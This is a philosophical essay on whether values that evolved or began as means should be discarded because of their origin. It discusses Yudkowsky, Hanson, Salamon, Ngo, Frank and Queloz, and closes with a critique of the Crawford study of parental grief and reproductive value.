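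McCluskey believes that people generally overstate how many of their goals are ends. He therefore decides to hold his goal of preserving his identity less firmly, and to be "a bit more accepting" of uploads that preserve it imperfectly. He compares the economist Robin Hanson with Yudkowsky, both of whose views he knows well. Hanson regards future AIs as humanity's descendants even if they are strange. Yudkowsky wants much more of present human values to survive, and McCluskey suggests that preserving identity and values was once a subgoal for Yudkowsky and has become an end. McCluskey says that Yudkowsky's values are harder to satisfy, though he doesn't say that this makes Yudkowsky wrong. So far as his own preferences can change, he would like to move them a little towards Hanson's.

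This is a sensible way to treat a value of uncertain origin, since it does little harm if the guess about the origin is wrong. But McCluskey describes the original goal as "empowerment or selective fitness", and the two call for different treatment. A person can aim at empowerment, which is roughly the ability to get what one wants. For example, someone might want successors like himself because he thinks they would carry on his projects. If he then learns that very different successors would do this just as well, he loses that reason for wanting a close resemblance and can ask whether he still cares about it.

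Selective fitness was never his aim in that way. If he wants his descendants to resemble him because ancestors with such preferences left more copies of their genes, then he didn't adopt the preference for a reason, so he has no reason that could have lapsed. He makes the same slip when he writes that evolution "intended" sex to be an instrumental value. He may still prefer to relax his standards, because he is less likely to be disappointed if he can be content with many possible futures, but that reason would be just as good if he had cared about resemblance from birth.

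## The case for discarding neither on grounds of origin

A mother whose child has died might read that parental grief evolved as part of an attachment that kept our ancestors' children alive. She could take this as an insult, as if it meant she was really mourning a lost chance to pass on her genes. Yudkowsky wrote in 2009 that he would once have felt something similar and thought of selection as a puppeteer working the parents' emotions, but that he had since changed his mind. If he was right to change it, learning where parental love came from gives nobody a reason to discard it, and the same may be true of the miser's love of money.

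### What it takes to care

Yudkowsky holds that a parent truly cares about a child if the parent's grief is real, unconditional, and not for the sake of anything else, even subconsciously. He would be very disturbed to learn that parents in general didn't grieve for a child they believed to be sterile, presumably because this would suggest that they had wanted the child for the sake of grandchildren. But he isn't disturbed by evidence that grief varies with a child's age roughly as selection would predict, because it doesn't show that any parent grieves with reproduction in mind.

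His other reason is that selection isn't an agent. If a nephew visits his aunt in hospital every day because he hopes to inherit her house, his hope makes the visits less kind than they look. Selection has no motives, so the mother's grief has no ulterior motive behind it that could make it false. Yudkowsky also asks how parental grief could have arisen without strong selection for it. If an evolved origin disqualified love, very little of what people call love would be left.

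None of this protects motives that people have now and hide, perhaps from themselves. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)*, imagines a man who falls in love with a beautiful woman's body, mind and soul. A cynical evolutionary psychologist might check ten years later whether his opinion of her mind had followed other people's ratings of her looks, though Yudkowsky doesn't present this as a finding. If it had, the man's love for her mind would have depended on something he hadn't noticed, but he would still have loved it. It would be much worse if he had never cared about her mind and had told himself that he did in order to seem committed.

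The example suggests that "unconditional" is too strong a requirement. Most love would fade under some conditions, and the man doesn't love his partner's mind as a means to her looks. What matters is that the love isn't for the sake of something else.

Yudkowsky thinks economists are more inclined than evolutionary psychologists to suspect that people are pretending, though he bases this mostly on talking to Robin Hanson, who disagrees with him about how much the boundary between evolved and present motives matters. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) describes methodological egoism, a rule under which researchers try to explain what people do as self-interested before accepting their more flattering accounts. The rule can expose real hypocrisy, such as when a man says he gives to charity to help the poor but gives only when his colleagues are watching.

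But the evidence has to be about what the man wants. In *Consciousness is All-Important*, the economist Bryan Caplan says that people often eat because they are hungry rather than to get nutrition, and that we can check this by making them choose between flavour and nutrition. Many will stuff themselves with tasty food they know is unhealthy. Pointing out the biological function of eating reveals nothing about what these people want, because that function was never their hidden motive.

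### Does the argument cover former means?

Allport's reluctant mother first looked after her baby as a means, but she came to love him. If her son died now, she would grieve for him, not for her reputation or lost support in her old age. By Yudkowsky's first reason, she truly cares about him, and the miser truly loves money in the same sense. Telling the mother otherwise because of what she wanted thirty years ago would be false as well as cruel.

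Yudkowsky's second reason doesn't carry over, because the young mother did have an aim, and so did the miser at twenty-five. Past aims can matter when they belong to somebody else. Suppose a father brings up his son to love the family business so that the son will work there for low pay. When the son finds out, he may feel used and stop loving the business, but he would be objecting to the manipulation. The miser's desire first served his own plans, so nobody manipulated him, and the worry that Yudkowsky's second reason answers doesn't apply to him.

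The extension works, though it rests entirely on the first reason. Yudkowsky might still resist it, because he expects people to revise what they worked out for themselves when circumstances change, and the miser hasn't revised his love of money. But this prediction is about means. Once the miser wants money for itself, he no longer wants it because of a calculation, so he has nothing to recalculate.

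The first reason is also limited, because sincerity shows that a desire is really someone's own but not that she should keep it. The woman outside the bakery truly craves the doughnut, but she still has good reason to walk past. To decide whether she should keep a desire, we also need to ask whether she stands by it, meaning that she is content to have it after considering how it affects her life and the other things she cares about. Most parents stand by their love for their children. The dieter doesn't stand by her craving, and the miser may or may not stand by the desire for money.

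On this view, someone who wants to discard a value has to say what is wrong with it now. Schmidtz points out that we never needed a reason to adopt the ends we find ourselves with, such as survival, but we do need a reason to reject them, which he says gives them "a certain normative inertia". A former means that has become an end seems to deserve the same treatment. The miser may have many reasons to reject his love of money, such as his loneliness, but the fact that he first wanted money to buy a house isn't one of them.

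### Values that work only as ends

Some values are useful only to people who don't hold them for their usefulness. The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* that this is true of many emotions. Prospect illustrates his theory with two restaurant partners, a cook and a bookkeeper. The cook could cheat by taking secret payments from suppliers, and the bookkeeper could cheat by hiding some of the takings. Either could earn 35,000 a year elsewhere.

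| Yearly income in thousands (illustrative) | Bookkeeper is honest | Bookkeeper cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook is honest** | 50 each | Cook 20, bookkeeper 65 |
| **Cook cheats** | Cook 65, bookkeeper 20 | 30 each |

Each partner earns more by cheating, whatever the other does (65 instead of 50, or 30 instead of 20). If both care only about income, they can foresee that they would both cheat and earn 30 each, so they stay in their old jobs and never open the restaurant.

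It doesn't help if the cook values honesty only as a means to a higher income, because one day a supplier will offer him a bribe that nobody else will ever know about, and he will earn more by taking it. A cook who would be ashamed to take the bribe will refuse it. If both partners are like this, and each can tell that the other is, they will open the restaurant and earn 50 each.

People do have to be able to tell who is honest. If p is the chance that the bookkeeper is honest, an honest cook can expect 50p + 20(1 − p), which is more than 35 only if p is above one half. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, says that a blush can embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but that being known as a blusher can be a great advantage when others need to trust you. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that emotions are so hard to fake.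 If con men could imitate an honest face perfectly, the cook would learn nothing by looking at his partner and would have to go by how common honest people are.

*Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz 2018) reconstructs a related argument about truthfulness by the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams imagines a small society with a shared language and no writing. Its members need to know about dangers and opportunities, and because they are in different places at different times, each can learn from what the others have seen. But telling the truth mostly benefits the listener. Someone who has found a good berry bush might do best to keep quiet about it while still listening to everyone else. If people valued truthfulness only for what it brought them, they would withhold information or lie whenever doing so benefited them, and nobody could rely on what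 they heard.

Queloz calls this structure self-effacing functionality, and gives four conditions for it:

1. The practice is useful to the people who engage in it.
2. Their motives for engaging in it don't depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
3. The practice would fail, or lose its use, without such motives.
4. People have such motives partly because the practice needs them.

Eating sweet fruit doesn't qualify. People eat it because they like it, and this liking may well have an evolutionary function, but if they stopped liking it they could still eat fruit for their health. The miser's love of money doesn't qualify either, since plenty of people save for a house without loving money.

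Honesty can meet these conditions whether it is an evolved end or a former means. One partner may have inherited a strong tendency to feel guilty. The other may have started telling the truth to escape a scolding, like the child in Mill's account of virtue. The restaurant needs both of them to care about honesty for its own sake now, however they came to do so.

A filter on former means could therefore do damage. Suppose the cook was honest in his first job only because he was afraid of being fired, and has since come to value honesty for itself. If he discovered this history and went back to treating honesty as a way to keep a job, he would take the envelope whenever he was sure nobody would find out. A perceptive partner wouldn't trust him, and he might lose the income that honesty was supposed to protect.

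### How far usefulness goes

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that Williams's account looks like thinly disguised utilitarianism, and that showing what truthfulness is useful for can only give it instrumental value. Queloz replies that people value truthfulness for its own sake, and that it is useful for them to value it this way. The two claims would conflict only if truthfulness were *merely* useful. Queloz's reply seems right. A parent can know that parental love helps children survive and still love a child just as much for its own sake.

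But the usefulness of a value can't make anyone hold it. If the cook doesn't care about honesty, he can't start caring just by noticing that honest people make better partners. Williams thought that people also have to make sense of the value by connecting it with their emotions and with other things they care about. The ancient Greeks connected truthfulness with honour and shame, and others have connected it with not wanting to manipulate people. Queloz accepts that the argument gives a determined deceiver no reason to stop. It mainly reassures people who already care about the truth that they needn't feel foolish for caring.

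Appealing to usefulness can also be a mistake. A 1989 review of Frank's book in the New York Review of Books criticises him for sliding between the claim that people care less about material gain than economists think and the claim that they get it less directly. The second claim would leave honesty without a defence when it brought no material gain. The review recalls three television technicians who tried to save a woman from a gunman in Manhattan in 1982. He shot all three dead. Their courage did them no good, but few people would conclude that they should have got rid of it beforehand.

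The same reasoning can defend values that many people would rather not have. The review discusses vengefulness, which can deter an attacker only if he believes that his victim will strike back even when it is too late to do any good. A vengeful person may be safer for it but still decide that she doesn't want to be someone who enjoys hurting her enemies. A value's usefulness should count when she decides whether to stand by it, but it isn't decisive.

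Frankfurt (2009) makes a more general argument in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*. He starts from the familiar idea that a means gets its value from the end it leads to, then argues that final ends are useful too, because someone who wanted nothing for its own sake would have nothing worth doing. This doesn't protect any particular end, since a miser who stopped valuing money for its own sake could come to value gardening instead. But it is a reason to be careful with filters that remove many ends at once. A man of seventy who gave up the one thing he cared about, on the grounds that it had begun as a means, might find nothing to replace it.

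### When an origin is evidence of a mistake

Someone who favours filtering could accept all this and still say that origins matter as evidence. Even if the miser's love of money is not faulty simply because it began as a means, that origin may make it more likely that something else is wrong with it. This is the best reply to the case for discarding neither, and it is partly right.

A basic desire can't be false the way a belief can. But people can be mistaken about whether a desire is basic or what will happen if they satisfy it, and they may keep it only because of such a mistake. A desire's origin is evidence against it only if that origin is more common among the desires people would give up after reflecting clearly than among those they would keep.

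Suppose a woman regards 100 of her values as ends and would give up 10 of them if she saw everything clearly (the numbers are invented). Six of those 10 began as means, as did 27 of the 90 she would keep. When she learns that a value began as a means, the chance that she would give it up rises from 10% to 6/33, or about 18%. That is a good reason to look at it more closely. But if she discarded everything that began as a means, she would lose 27 values worth keeping to get rid of 6.

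Learning that a value evolved may help her even less. If selection favoured 8 of the 10 values she would give up and 72 of the 90 she would keep, the chance that she would give up a value is 10% whether or not it evolved. She needs to know something more specific, such as whether the conditions in which the value evolved still hold.

Smyth (2023), in *Purity and Practical Reason*, makes a similar demand of Queloz's method. In a simple society, people might take up hunting because they need food and there are animals nearby. Most people in rich countries today also need food and have animals nearby, but it would be silly to conclude that they feed themselves by hunting. The description leaves out that food in the simple society was scarce and that nobody else would provide it. Smyth argues that we have to compare the two societies in as much detail as it takes to explain why the practice arose.

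The craving for sugar fails this comparison because food is no longer scarce for most people in rich countries. Its history is therefore evidence against the assumption that what tastes good must be good for you. Evolutionary history can also be a warning if selection favoured a desire despite the harm it did to the people who had it, as in the example of the men who enjoy fighting. Parental love is different because it never rested on an assumption about genes that could turn out to be wrong.

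The conditions that made it useful to value honesty for itself may hold in some settings and not in others. Queloz allows that a society could in principle reward truthfulness so systematically that nobody would need to value it for itself. A restaurant with a camera over every till is a small step in that direction. But Gintis and Khurana argue that where people can't write or enforce complete contracts, motives such as honesty and integrity lead to better results for both sides than financial incentives alone. In much of business, then, the conditions still hold. If they stopped holding, honest people would lose one argument for honesty but could still care about it as much as before.

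The most common mistake about former means may be to think that a desire has become an end when it hasn't. Gloor (2015) notes in *Means and Ends* that people can mistake an instrumental value for a terminal one if the two usually go together. Someone might believe that they value biodiversity for itself when they value what it does for ecosystems, science and human well-being. To check, they could imagine a rare rodent species going extinct with no effect on any of these. If they wouldn't mind, biodiversity has probably always been a means for them.

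The miser could try something similar. If he says he loves money for itself but lies awake worrying that he will end up poor, his desire still depends partly on the belief that he could, and learning that his finances are secure might weaken it. Knowing that he first wanted money for security would be a useful clue to this. But if he is quite sure that he will never need the money and still wants it, the origin of his desire is no longer a reason to discard it.

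## The view that the two kinds cannot be separated

Filtering values by origin works only if people can tell which origin a value has. Some critics doubt that they can, even in principle. They think that selection, learning and planning are so mixed in human motives that it often makes no sense to ask whether a value evolved or began as a means. If they are right, neither filter could be used.

### A fear of heights

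Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, raised this doubt in 2009 in a reply to Yudkowsky, who draws a sharp line between what happens in a brain and what happened in evolutionary history. Salamon described a creature for which the line would be easy to draw. It would be born with fixed ends, such as keeping its children alive, and would work out everything else as a means, such as wearing a seat belt. If it learned that seat belts did no good, it would immediately stop wanting to wear one.

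People aren't like that. Her example is her own fear of heights, which selection made humans quick to acquire. Her fear weakens when she believes a cliff is safe, but it doesn't disappear. It also depends on whether she has been badly hurt in a fall, even if she knows this height is different and harmless. She asked whether the fear was an end, a subgoal of avoiding harm, or a sort of evolved belief that she feels as an emotion.

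Yudkowsky answered that Salamon had shown only that the human mind is messy. Natural selection is messy too, in its own way, but that doesn't make it hard to tell the two apart. This seems right, though incomplete. The deaths of ancestors who walked too close to the edge are different events from what goes on in Salamon's head on a cliff, so whether selection favoured a desire is still a separate question from whether she ever held it as a means.

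Salamon replied that she could distinguish the two processes as well as he could, but she doubted whether motives divide in the same way. If a woman has been reading a page for the past minute, we can draw a sharp line between the woman as she was until thirty seconds ago and as she has been since. But it is odd to ask which of the two has the motive for reading it. In Salamon's view, a motive is a rough description that helps us predict what someone will do, and it may fit selection and learning together better than it fits either one alone.

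The comparison shows that one motive can have causes on both sides of a line, but we can classify a desire without assigning it to one side. Selection presumably favoured the fear of heights, and Salamon never made herself afraid in order to stay safe, so her fear belongs with the evolved ends. If a roofer deliberately trained himself to feel uneasy near an edge, and still felt uneasy on a stepladder after he retired, his unease would be a former means.

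It is harder to say how much of her wish to step back from the edge is basic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would pay $50 to avoid standing on an open ledge and $20 to avoid standing over the same drop on a glass floor that she knows is safe. Some of the $30 difference may come from fear as well as from her belief that the ledge is dangerous, because fear can make a drop look more dangerous than it is. There may be no exact division between the basic part of her aversion and the part that comes from belief, and Yudkowsky's answer doesn't provide one. She can still be fairly sure that the $20 doesn't depend on a belief that the glass will break.

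Salamon also pointed out that ends can respond to information, much as beliefs do. A man may find his partner more attractive after learning that other people find her attractive, without expecting to gain anything from it. This complicates the test of correcting a belief to see whether a desire goes away. If his attraction fades when he learns that his friends don't share it, it may have been derived from a wish to impress them, or their opinion may have changed how she looks to him, in which case it wasn't derived.

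### Words that leave the origin open

Robin Hanson agrees that we can distinguish strategies that selection built into our genes from those a brain works out consciously and those it works out unconsciously. But he thinks most actions probably owe a good deal to all three, and that we often don't know how much each contributes. He therefore wants a word that covers all three, and expects people would use it more often than the specific words.

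Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about why the logician Raymond Smullyan wrote puzzle books in informal language. Yudkowsky thought Smullyan wanted readers to understand the puzzles, and had enough status to get away with writing that way. Hanson replied that humans evolved to do things that signal high status while believing that they do them for nobler reasons. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay about cynicism, Hanson explains that he didn't mean that people make complex mental plans to deceive themselves. He accepts that Smullyan may well have consciously intended to be understood. He says that he tends to look at more distant causes of behaviour, and Yudkowsky at closer ones.

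So the two men may have agreed about Smullyan all along. "He does it for status" has the same double meaning that Buller found in "in order to", and each seems to have had a different sense in mind.

Yudkowsky suggested the neutral wording that a behaviour is "optimized" to signal status, which leaves open whether selection or the person did the optimizing. He objected that this predicts very little. Suppose managers are rude to their subordinates because rudeness signals status. If the rudeness is an inherited response that no longer depends on wanting status, they might be just as rude in anonymous messages, where it can't impress anyone. If it is a strategy, they should be rudest in front of the people they most want to impress, and styles of rudeness should vary between cultures as clothes do. Someone who knows only that the rudeness is "optimized" for status can't predict how anonymity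 will affect it.

Hanson objected that wanting to tell these possibilities apart doesn't give us the evidence to do it. Yudkowsky replied that he could keep two hypotheses separate without knowing which was true. Both points are fair. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has a virus or a bacterial infection can usefully say "infection", but should find out which it is before prescribing antibiotics. Similarly, a neutral word is often enough to describe behaviour, but someone who proposes to give up a value because of where it came from needs to know where it came from.

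Hanson's claim is also about actions, and one action can serve several desires. Smullyan might have wanted to be understood, enjoyed making jokes, and liked being admired. His informal style would then have had mixed motives, but it wouldn't follow that each of those desires had a mixed origin.

Hanson notes that the law often draws a different line, between conscious intention and every other cause inside a person. For identifying former means, it seems better to group conscious and unconscious strategies together, as Yudkowsky does. Suppose a clerk befriends his manager's nephew hoping for a promotion, but doesn't admit this to himself. He is still using the friendship as a means. If he later comes to care about the nephew for his own sake, the friendship will be a former means, even though the clerk would sincerely deny that it was ever a means.

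### Strategies that harden into values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further than Salamon or Hanson, arguing in a post on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He opened that page in April 2020, but the post is probably from early 2026, since an essay replying to it appeared on 18 February that year.

Ngo starts with an analogy in which we sort genes into instrumental ones, which help an organism reproduce, and terminal ones, which are the "payload" that the others exist to pass on. No genes are terminal, but we might count the ones for chlorophyll as terminal because plants need them so badly that they hardly ever change. This would even lead to correct predictions, since a plant's other genes do tend to evolve in ways that help to pass them on. Genes like these become hard to replace when they evolve early and later genes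 have to be compatible with them, because replacing them would break everything that depends on them.

Ngo thinks human values grow in a similar way. People start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them. The strategies harden and give rise to further strategies, which harden in turn. For example, a boy who wants his mother's approval might try to do well at school, come to care about being clever, and take up chess because clever people play it. At thirty he might organize his life around chess and seldom think about his mother's approval. Ngo would describe which of the man's goals "have power over" which others and which would be easiest to replace, and he sees no need to add that some of them are terminal.

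One reply in the thread says that Ngo has spelled out the distinction he wants to drop. This seems correct. The boy's desire to do well is derived when he first studies to win approval, and it becomes basic once he wants to do well for its own sake. Mill and Allport described the same kind of change. If Ngo is right about how values grow, former means are very common, but they are still different from means.

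Another reply is the familiar point that derived desires change with beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only for their health may stop if they learn that it does them no good.

Power and replaceability don't capture this difference. A woman with diabetes may want insulin more than almost anything else, and have no substitute for it. She may also like a certain tune, but give it up without much regret if it annoys her neighbours. By Ngo's measures, her desire for insulin ranks far above her liking for the tune. But if a doctor cured her diabetes, she would stop wanting insulin and still like the tune. We can predict this only if we know that she wanted the insulin as a means.

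The gene analogy fails at the same point. Unlike people, genes have no beliefs about what they are for, so there are no beliefs to correct that would show whether one gene is "for the sake of" another. Another objection, from biology, is that if anything in evolution resembles an agent with interests, the best candidate is the individual gene. Each gene variant spreads or dies out on its own, and a species' evolution doesn't value the old genes it carries.

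### Can a hardened strategy be dismissed?

The longest reply compares a mind to an organization, with original goals as the founders and subgoals as the employees. A few founders hire people to help them, and those people hire others, until there are six layers of middle management. Most subgoals can be dismissed when they stop helping, but some are hard to dismiss, and a few end up pushing the founders around. Original goals can also fade away or be forced out. In the reply's example, a man whose job rewards lying reasons that honesty is only a means to an end. He starts deceiving people for the greater good and overrides his conscience, although honesty had been one of his highest goals since childhood.

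This keeps Ngo's plausible point that goals can gain and lose power, while still distinguishing an employee who serves a purpose from one who has gained influence of their own. Ngo uses the same comparison to defend his view when another commenter objects that any new goal competes with the existing ones. He replies that it does so no more than a new employee harms existing employees. He assumes that people can't create a goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire someone without giving them some influence over its culture.

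That assumption is doubtful. People can often work out what to do directly from a goal they already have. Someone who wants to visit a friend, for example, can buy a train ticket without coming to care about tickets. The commenter also mentions things that people love after trying them once, for no particular purpose. Those ends have no strategy behind them, so not every end is a hardened strategy.

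The organization comparison raises a harder question, whether it is good for means to become ends. Suppose a small research charity grows into a huge corporation that cares about profit, publicity and beating its rivals. The reply suggests that if the founders could have pressed a button, with no downside, to ensure that the money would eventually go to the charity's original purpose, they should have pressed it, and that a more rational person would likewise stop means from turning into ends.

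The answer may well be yes for the charity, whose donors gave money for a particular purpose. But it isn't clear who the founders of a person would be. A surgeon's earliest values were probably milk, warmth and company. She would have no obvious reason to press a button that made her love of surgery, her friendships and her sense of justice serve only those. Early values don't have authority over later ones just because they came first. Ngo doesn't show that later values are improvements, either. He describes new goals that satisfy the old ones and go far beyond them, but the miser's strategy also became a goal, and it left him with little else.

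Ngo's practical advice applies even if we keep the distinction. He suggests that people find ways for their goals to work together, especially by forming new goals that keep the most important parts of the old ones. Someone torn between seeing friends and getting fit could join a football team, regardless of whether each goal evolved or began as a means to something else.

The February 2026 essay proposes a milder revision, in which the two kinds differ by degree, according to how closely one goal controls another. A man who wants coffee only for the caffeine will switch to tea if the machine is broken, and a desire for coffee that kept pushing him towards the café would be a nuisance. A man who loves coffee may go to the café anyway. Many people are somewhere in between, but the essay suggests that goals tend to cluster towards the two ends of the scale. This view fits Salamon's fear of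 heights and the woman who runs partly for her health, and clear cases can still be assigned to one kind or the other.

### Desires shaped by reward

Rewards shape some desires during a person's life, so those desires come neither from selection alone nor from planning. *ricraz's shortform*, which collects the same posts under Ngo's username, includes a passage from supporters of shard theory, a view of values as many learned impulses that compete for control. They describe a baby who already grabs and drinks any juice in front of it. One day the juice is behind the baby, who happens to turn round, sees it and drinks. Drinking produces a reward, a brain signal that strengthens whatever the baby has just done. After many repetitions, the baby turns round whenever it thinks the juice is behind it. Later it begins to favour plans that lead to juice.

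The baby doesn't have to seek juice as a means to reward. Natural selection likewise gave people a taste for sweet things without giving them a desire for fitness. Reward and selection both strengthen or spread a disposition because of its past effects, and the individual doesn't need to know about either process. One of Yudkowsky's critics argued on similar grounds that his line can't be very sharp, because the brain goes through a kind of evolution within a lifetime.

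Selection and reward still differ, because selection worked on ancestors and reward works on the person who has the desire. But their resemblance matters more for the argument about lapsed reasons. If the rewards that shaped a desire have stopped, the person hasn't lost a reason for it, since the rewards were the desire's cause, not its purpose.

People do not seem to be secretly pursuing reward, even if past rewards shaped their values. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo suggests that people choose goals that fit their picture of themselves, for example as a good person. A commenter on the post traces such identities back to whatever brought neurochemical rewards in the past, but adds that people can endure torture without giving up those identities. A prisoner who refuses under torture to name her friends may have become loyal because her parents praised loyalty when she was small. But if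 she were now pursuing reward, it would be very strange to choose the torture.

A person never held desires of this kind as a means. Whether they are also evolved ends depends on what is desired. The baby's liking for juice is an evolved end, because selection favoured a taste for sweet things, but the fondness for a tune from a childhood home isn't, even though the capacity to learn from reward evolved.

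The mechanism alone therefore doesn't determine how to classify a desire. Suppose a boy's grandfather always let him play with old coins while they ate cake together, and the boy grew up loving coins. Association may have produced his love of coins and the miser's love of money in much the same way. But the miser once wanted money to buy a house, whereas the boy never wanted coins as a means to anything. Only the miser's love is a former means, so a filter on former means would remove it and leave the boy's alone. A filter on evolved ends would also leave the boy's love of coins alone.

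When the baby first turns round, it probably has no desire to turn, and reward has just made the movement more likely. Once it expects to find juice behind it and turns for that reason, the desire to turn is derived. There may be no exact moment when this desire begins, so some early cases may have no definite answer.

With older children, a value is usually one kind or the other, but it can be hard to tell which. Suppose a girl practises the piano and her father smiles whenever she plays. If she plays to make him smile and later comes to love playing, her love of it is a former means. If his smiles made playing pleasant but she never played to get them, her love of it is not a former means. Her practice could look the same to an observer in both cases, and as an adult she may not remember which it was.

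## What experiments show about which kind a value is

The pianist can't remember whether she ever played in order to make her father smile, but she might hope to find out by experiment. Yudkowsky's sharp distinction between brains and evolutionary history suggests one. If a brain worked something out as a means, it can work it out again when circumstances change. Natural selection can't do this within a lifetime, so a disposition it favoured long ago should persist even where it no longer serves its function. In the recomputation test, an experimenter therefore changes what a behaviour leads to, makes sure the person knows, and sees whether the behaviour changes too.

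### What ought to change

Yudkowsky applies this test in his predictions about rude managers. Managers can't impress anyone with an anonymous message, so those who are rude only as a strategy should stop being rude when they write one. If the rudeness is an inherited response, anonymity might even make it worse, because managers can indulge it without damaging their reputations.

The effect of an audience is harder to interpret. Rudeness that gets worse in front of other people could be a strategy to impress them. But selection could also have favoured men who, without noticing, are ruder to lower-ranking men when attractive women are watching. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to change what the men believe, for example by telling them that the women in the room despise rudeness. Men who were being rude to impress the women would then become more polite, while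 men with the evolved tendency might stay just as rude.

A desire can also change without having been a means. Suppose a woman who loves oysters eats a dozen and then spends the night vomiting because of a stomach bug she caught from her son. She knows the oysters were harmless, but the smell disgusts her for months. If her taste for oysters had depended on what she believed they would do to her, knowing about the bug would have preserved it. Selection presumably favoured animals that avoided whatever they had eaten before falling ill, and this response depends on when she fell ill, not on what she believes about the cause. So to tell whether a desire was a means, we need to know whether it follows the person's beliefs about what it leads to, not just whether it changes.

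A more serious limitation is that former means don't follow such beliefs either. The miser still loves his money, though he has known for years that he will never spend it. The recomputation test can show that this love is basic, but it would give the same result for a mother's love of her child. To tell an evolved end from a former means, we also need to know whether the desire suits the conditions in which our ancestors lived, as an evolved end should, or those in which this person took it up, as a former means should.

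| | Derived desire | Former means | Evolved end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person learns that it no longer leads to anything else** | It fades | It stays | It stays |
| **People with different upbringings** | They differ if their beliefs differ | They often differ | They are often alike |
| **Conditions it fits best** | Those the person believes in now | Those of the person's own past | Those of ancestors |

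These are tendencies, and some values will be exceptions. A fear of heights, for example, is an evolved end, but it also depends on whether someone has had a bad fall. The best-known study of parental grief relies on the last row.

### Grief for imagined children

Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang published the study in 1989 as *Human Grief*. They asked 436 Canadians to imagine that two sons or two daughters of different ages had died in a car accident, and to say which child a parent would grieve for more. The ten ages were one day and 1, 2, 6, 10, 13, 17, 20, 30 and 50 years.

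The researchers turned these choices into a curve using a method devised by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It places two ages further apart the more people agree on which death would cause more grief. In a simple version, if 69% of people choose the ten-year-old over the two-year-old, the two ages are half a standard deviation apart, and if 84% do, they are one standard deviation apart.

The researchers compared the curve with reproductive value, which is roughly the number of children that someone of a given age can still expect to have. Leaving out an adjustment for population growth, the reproductive value of a person aged a is

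v(a) = the sum, over every age x from a onwards, of (l_x / l_a) × m_x

where l_x is the chance that a newborn will survive to age x, and m_x is the average number of children people have at that age. It may seem odd that this number can rise as a child gets older, but a newborn might die before growing up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who reach fifteen go on to have four children each. If half of all newborns reach fifteen, a newborn's reproductive value is 2. If 90% of ten-year-olds do, theirs is 3.6. It reaches 4 at fifteen, and then falls as people have their children and grow older. In a rich country where 99% of newborns reach fifteen and then have 1.8 children each, it hardly rises at all during childhood, from 1.78 to 1.8.

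Yudkowsky reports in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment* that imagined grief rose with the child's age until just before adolescence and then began to fall. Its correlation with reproductive value in present-day Canada, which the researchers calculated from figures for British Columbia, was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The correlation was 0.92 when they used reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. The correlations were also high for men's and women's answers separately, and for sons and daughters separately.

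Yudkowsky thinks this is strong evidence against a hidden motive. If parents were unconsciously working out how many grandchildren each child would give them, their grief would reflect the conditions they live in, where nearly every baby survives. It instead fits the conditions of a people whose babies often died. He takes this to support his view that parents care about their children for the children's own sake.

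Perhaps Canadian parents do want grandchildren, but estimate their chances with an unconscious rule that suits hunter-gatherers. Their grief would then follow the same curve. An experimenter could test this by keeping the child's age fixed and asking about a child the parent knows is sterile. Parents who wanted the child for the sake of grandchildren should grieve less for that child, even if they estimate the chances badly. If beliefs about the child's fertility made no difference to grief, it would make little sense to call the rule a motive for having grandchildren.

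Robin Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had ruled out only one extreme. Even if parents don't track reproductive value accurately, it doesn't follow that they care about a child only for the child's own sake. Yudkowsky agreed that love may respond to things parents don't realize they are considering, such as whether a child seems likely to do well in life. He denied only that parents have reproduction as a conscious or unconscious goal. His reply is consistent with the study but makes his conclusion more modest, because a parent with no thought of grandchildren could still love a promising child more than a struggling one.

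### How much the curve can bear

The respondents were adults in general, imagining how some other parent would feel. Yudkowsky admits that this is inelegant, though he understands that the results agreed well with research on how real parents' grief varies with a child's age. He also argues that imagined grief ought to matter to selection rather than actual grief, because the prospect of losing a child makes a parent pull the child away from the river, while grief after the death can't save the child. This is a good defence of studying what parents expect to feel, but a weaker defence of studying strangers' opinions, which could reflect a shared idea of which deaths are most tragic.

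Thurstone's method measures how far people agree about which death would cause more grief, not how much grief they expect. If everyone thought that a parent would grieve slightly more for a ten-year-old than for a baby, the method would place the two ages far apart. The resulting curve could match reproductive value closely even if the differences in expected grief were tiny.

The correlation of 0.92 is also less impressive than it looks, because it was calculated from ten points, one for each age. Yudkowsky gives a sample size of 221 beside it, which differs from the 436 people in the description of the procedure, but both figures count people, not points in the correlation. Asking more people would make the grief curve more precise but would not add points.

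Those ten points also lie on smooth curves, which are easy to match. For example, one line might climb steadily from birth to age ten and then fall steadily to zero at fifty, while another does the same but peaks at twenty. At the study's ten ages, the two lines have a correlation of about 0.8. Anything that rises through childhood and falls later in life will tend to correlate well with reproductive value, even if it has nothing to do with reproduction.

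Affection might rise like this simply because parents have known an older child for longer. Their grief might then fall for grown children, who have left home and whose company they depend on less. The resulting curve could fit the !Kung figures better than the Canadian ones, because reproductive value in Canada barely rises during childhood and almost any curve that does rise then will fit it badly.

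Reproductive value may not be the right measure for an evolutionary theory of grief, because it leaves out the food and effort the parent would still have to put into raising the child. Suppose a two-year-old can expect to give the parent 3 grandchildren and a twelve-year-old 4, but the resources needed to finish raising them could otherwise have gained the parent 1.5 grandchildren for the two-year-old and 0.2 for the twelve-year-old. The net losses are then 1.5 and 3.8, so the older child's death is more than twice as large a loss, instead of a third larger. Yudkowsky wonders whether including these resources would make the correlation even higher. It could also lower it, and then the close fit to the simpler curve would look like coincidence.

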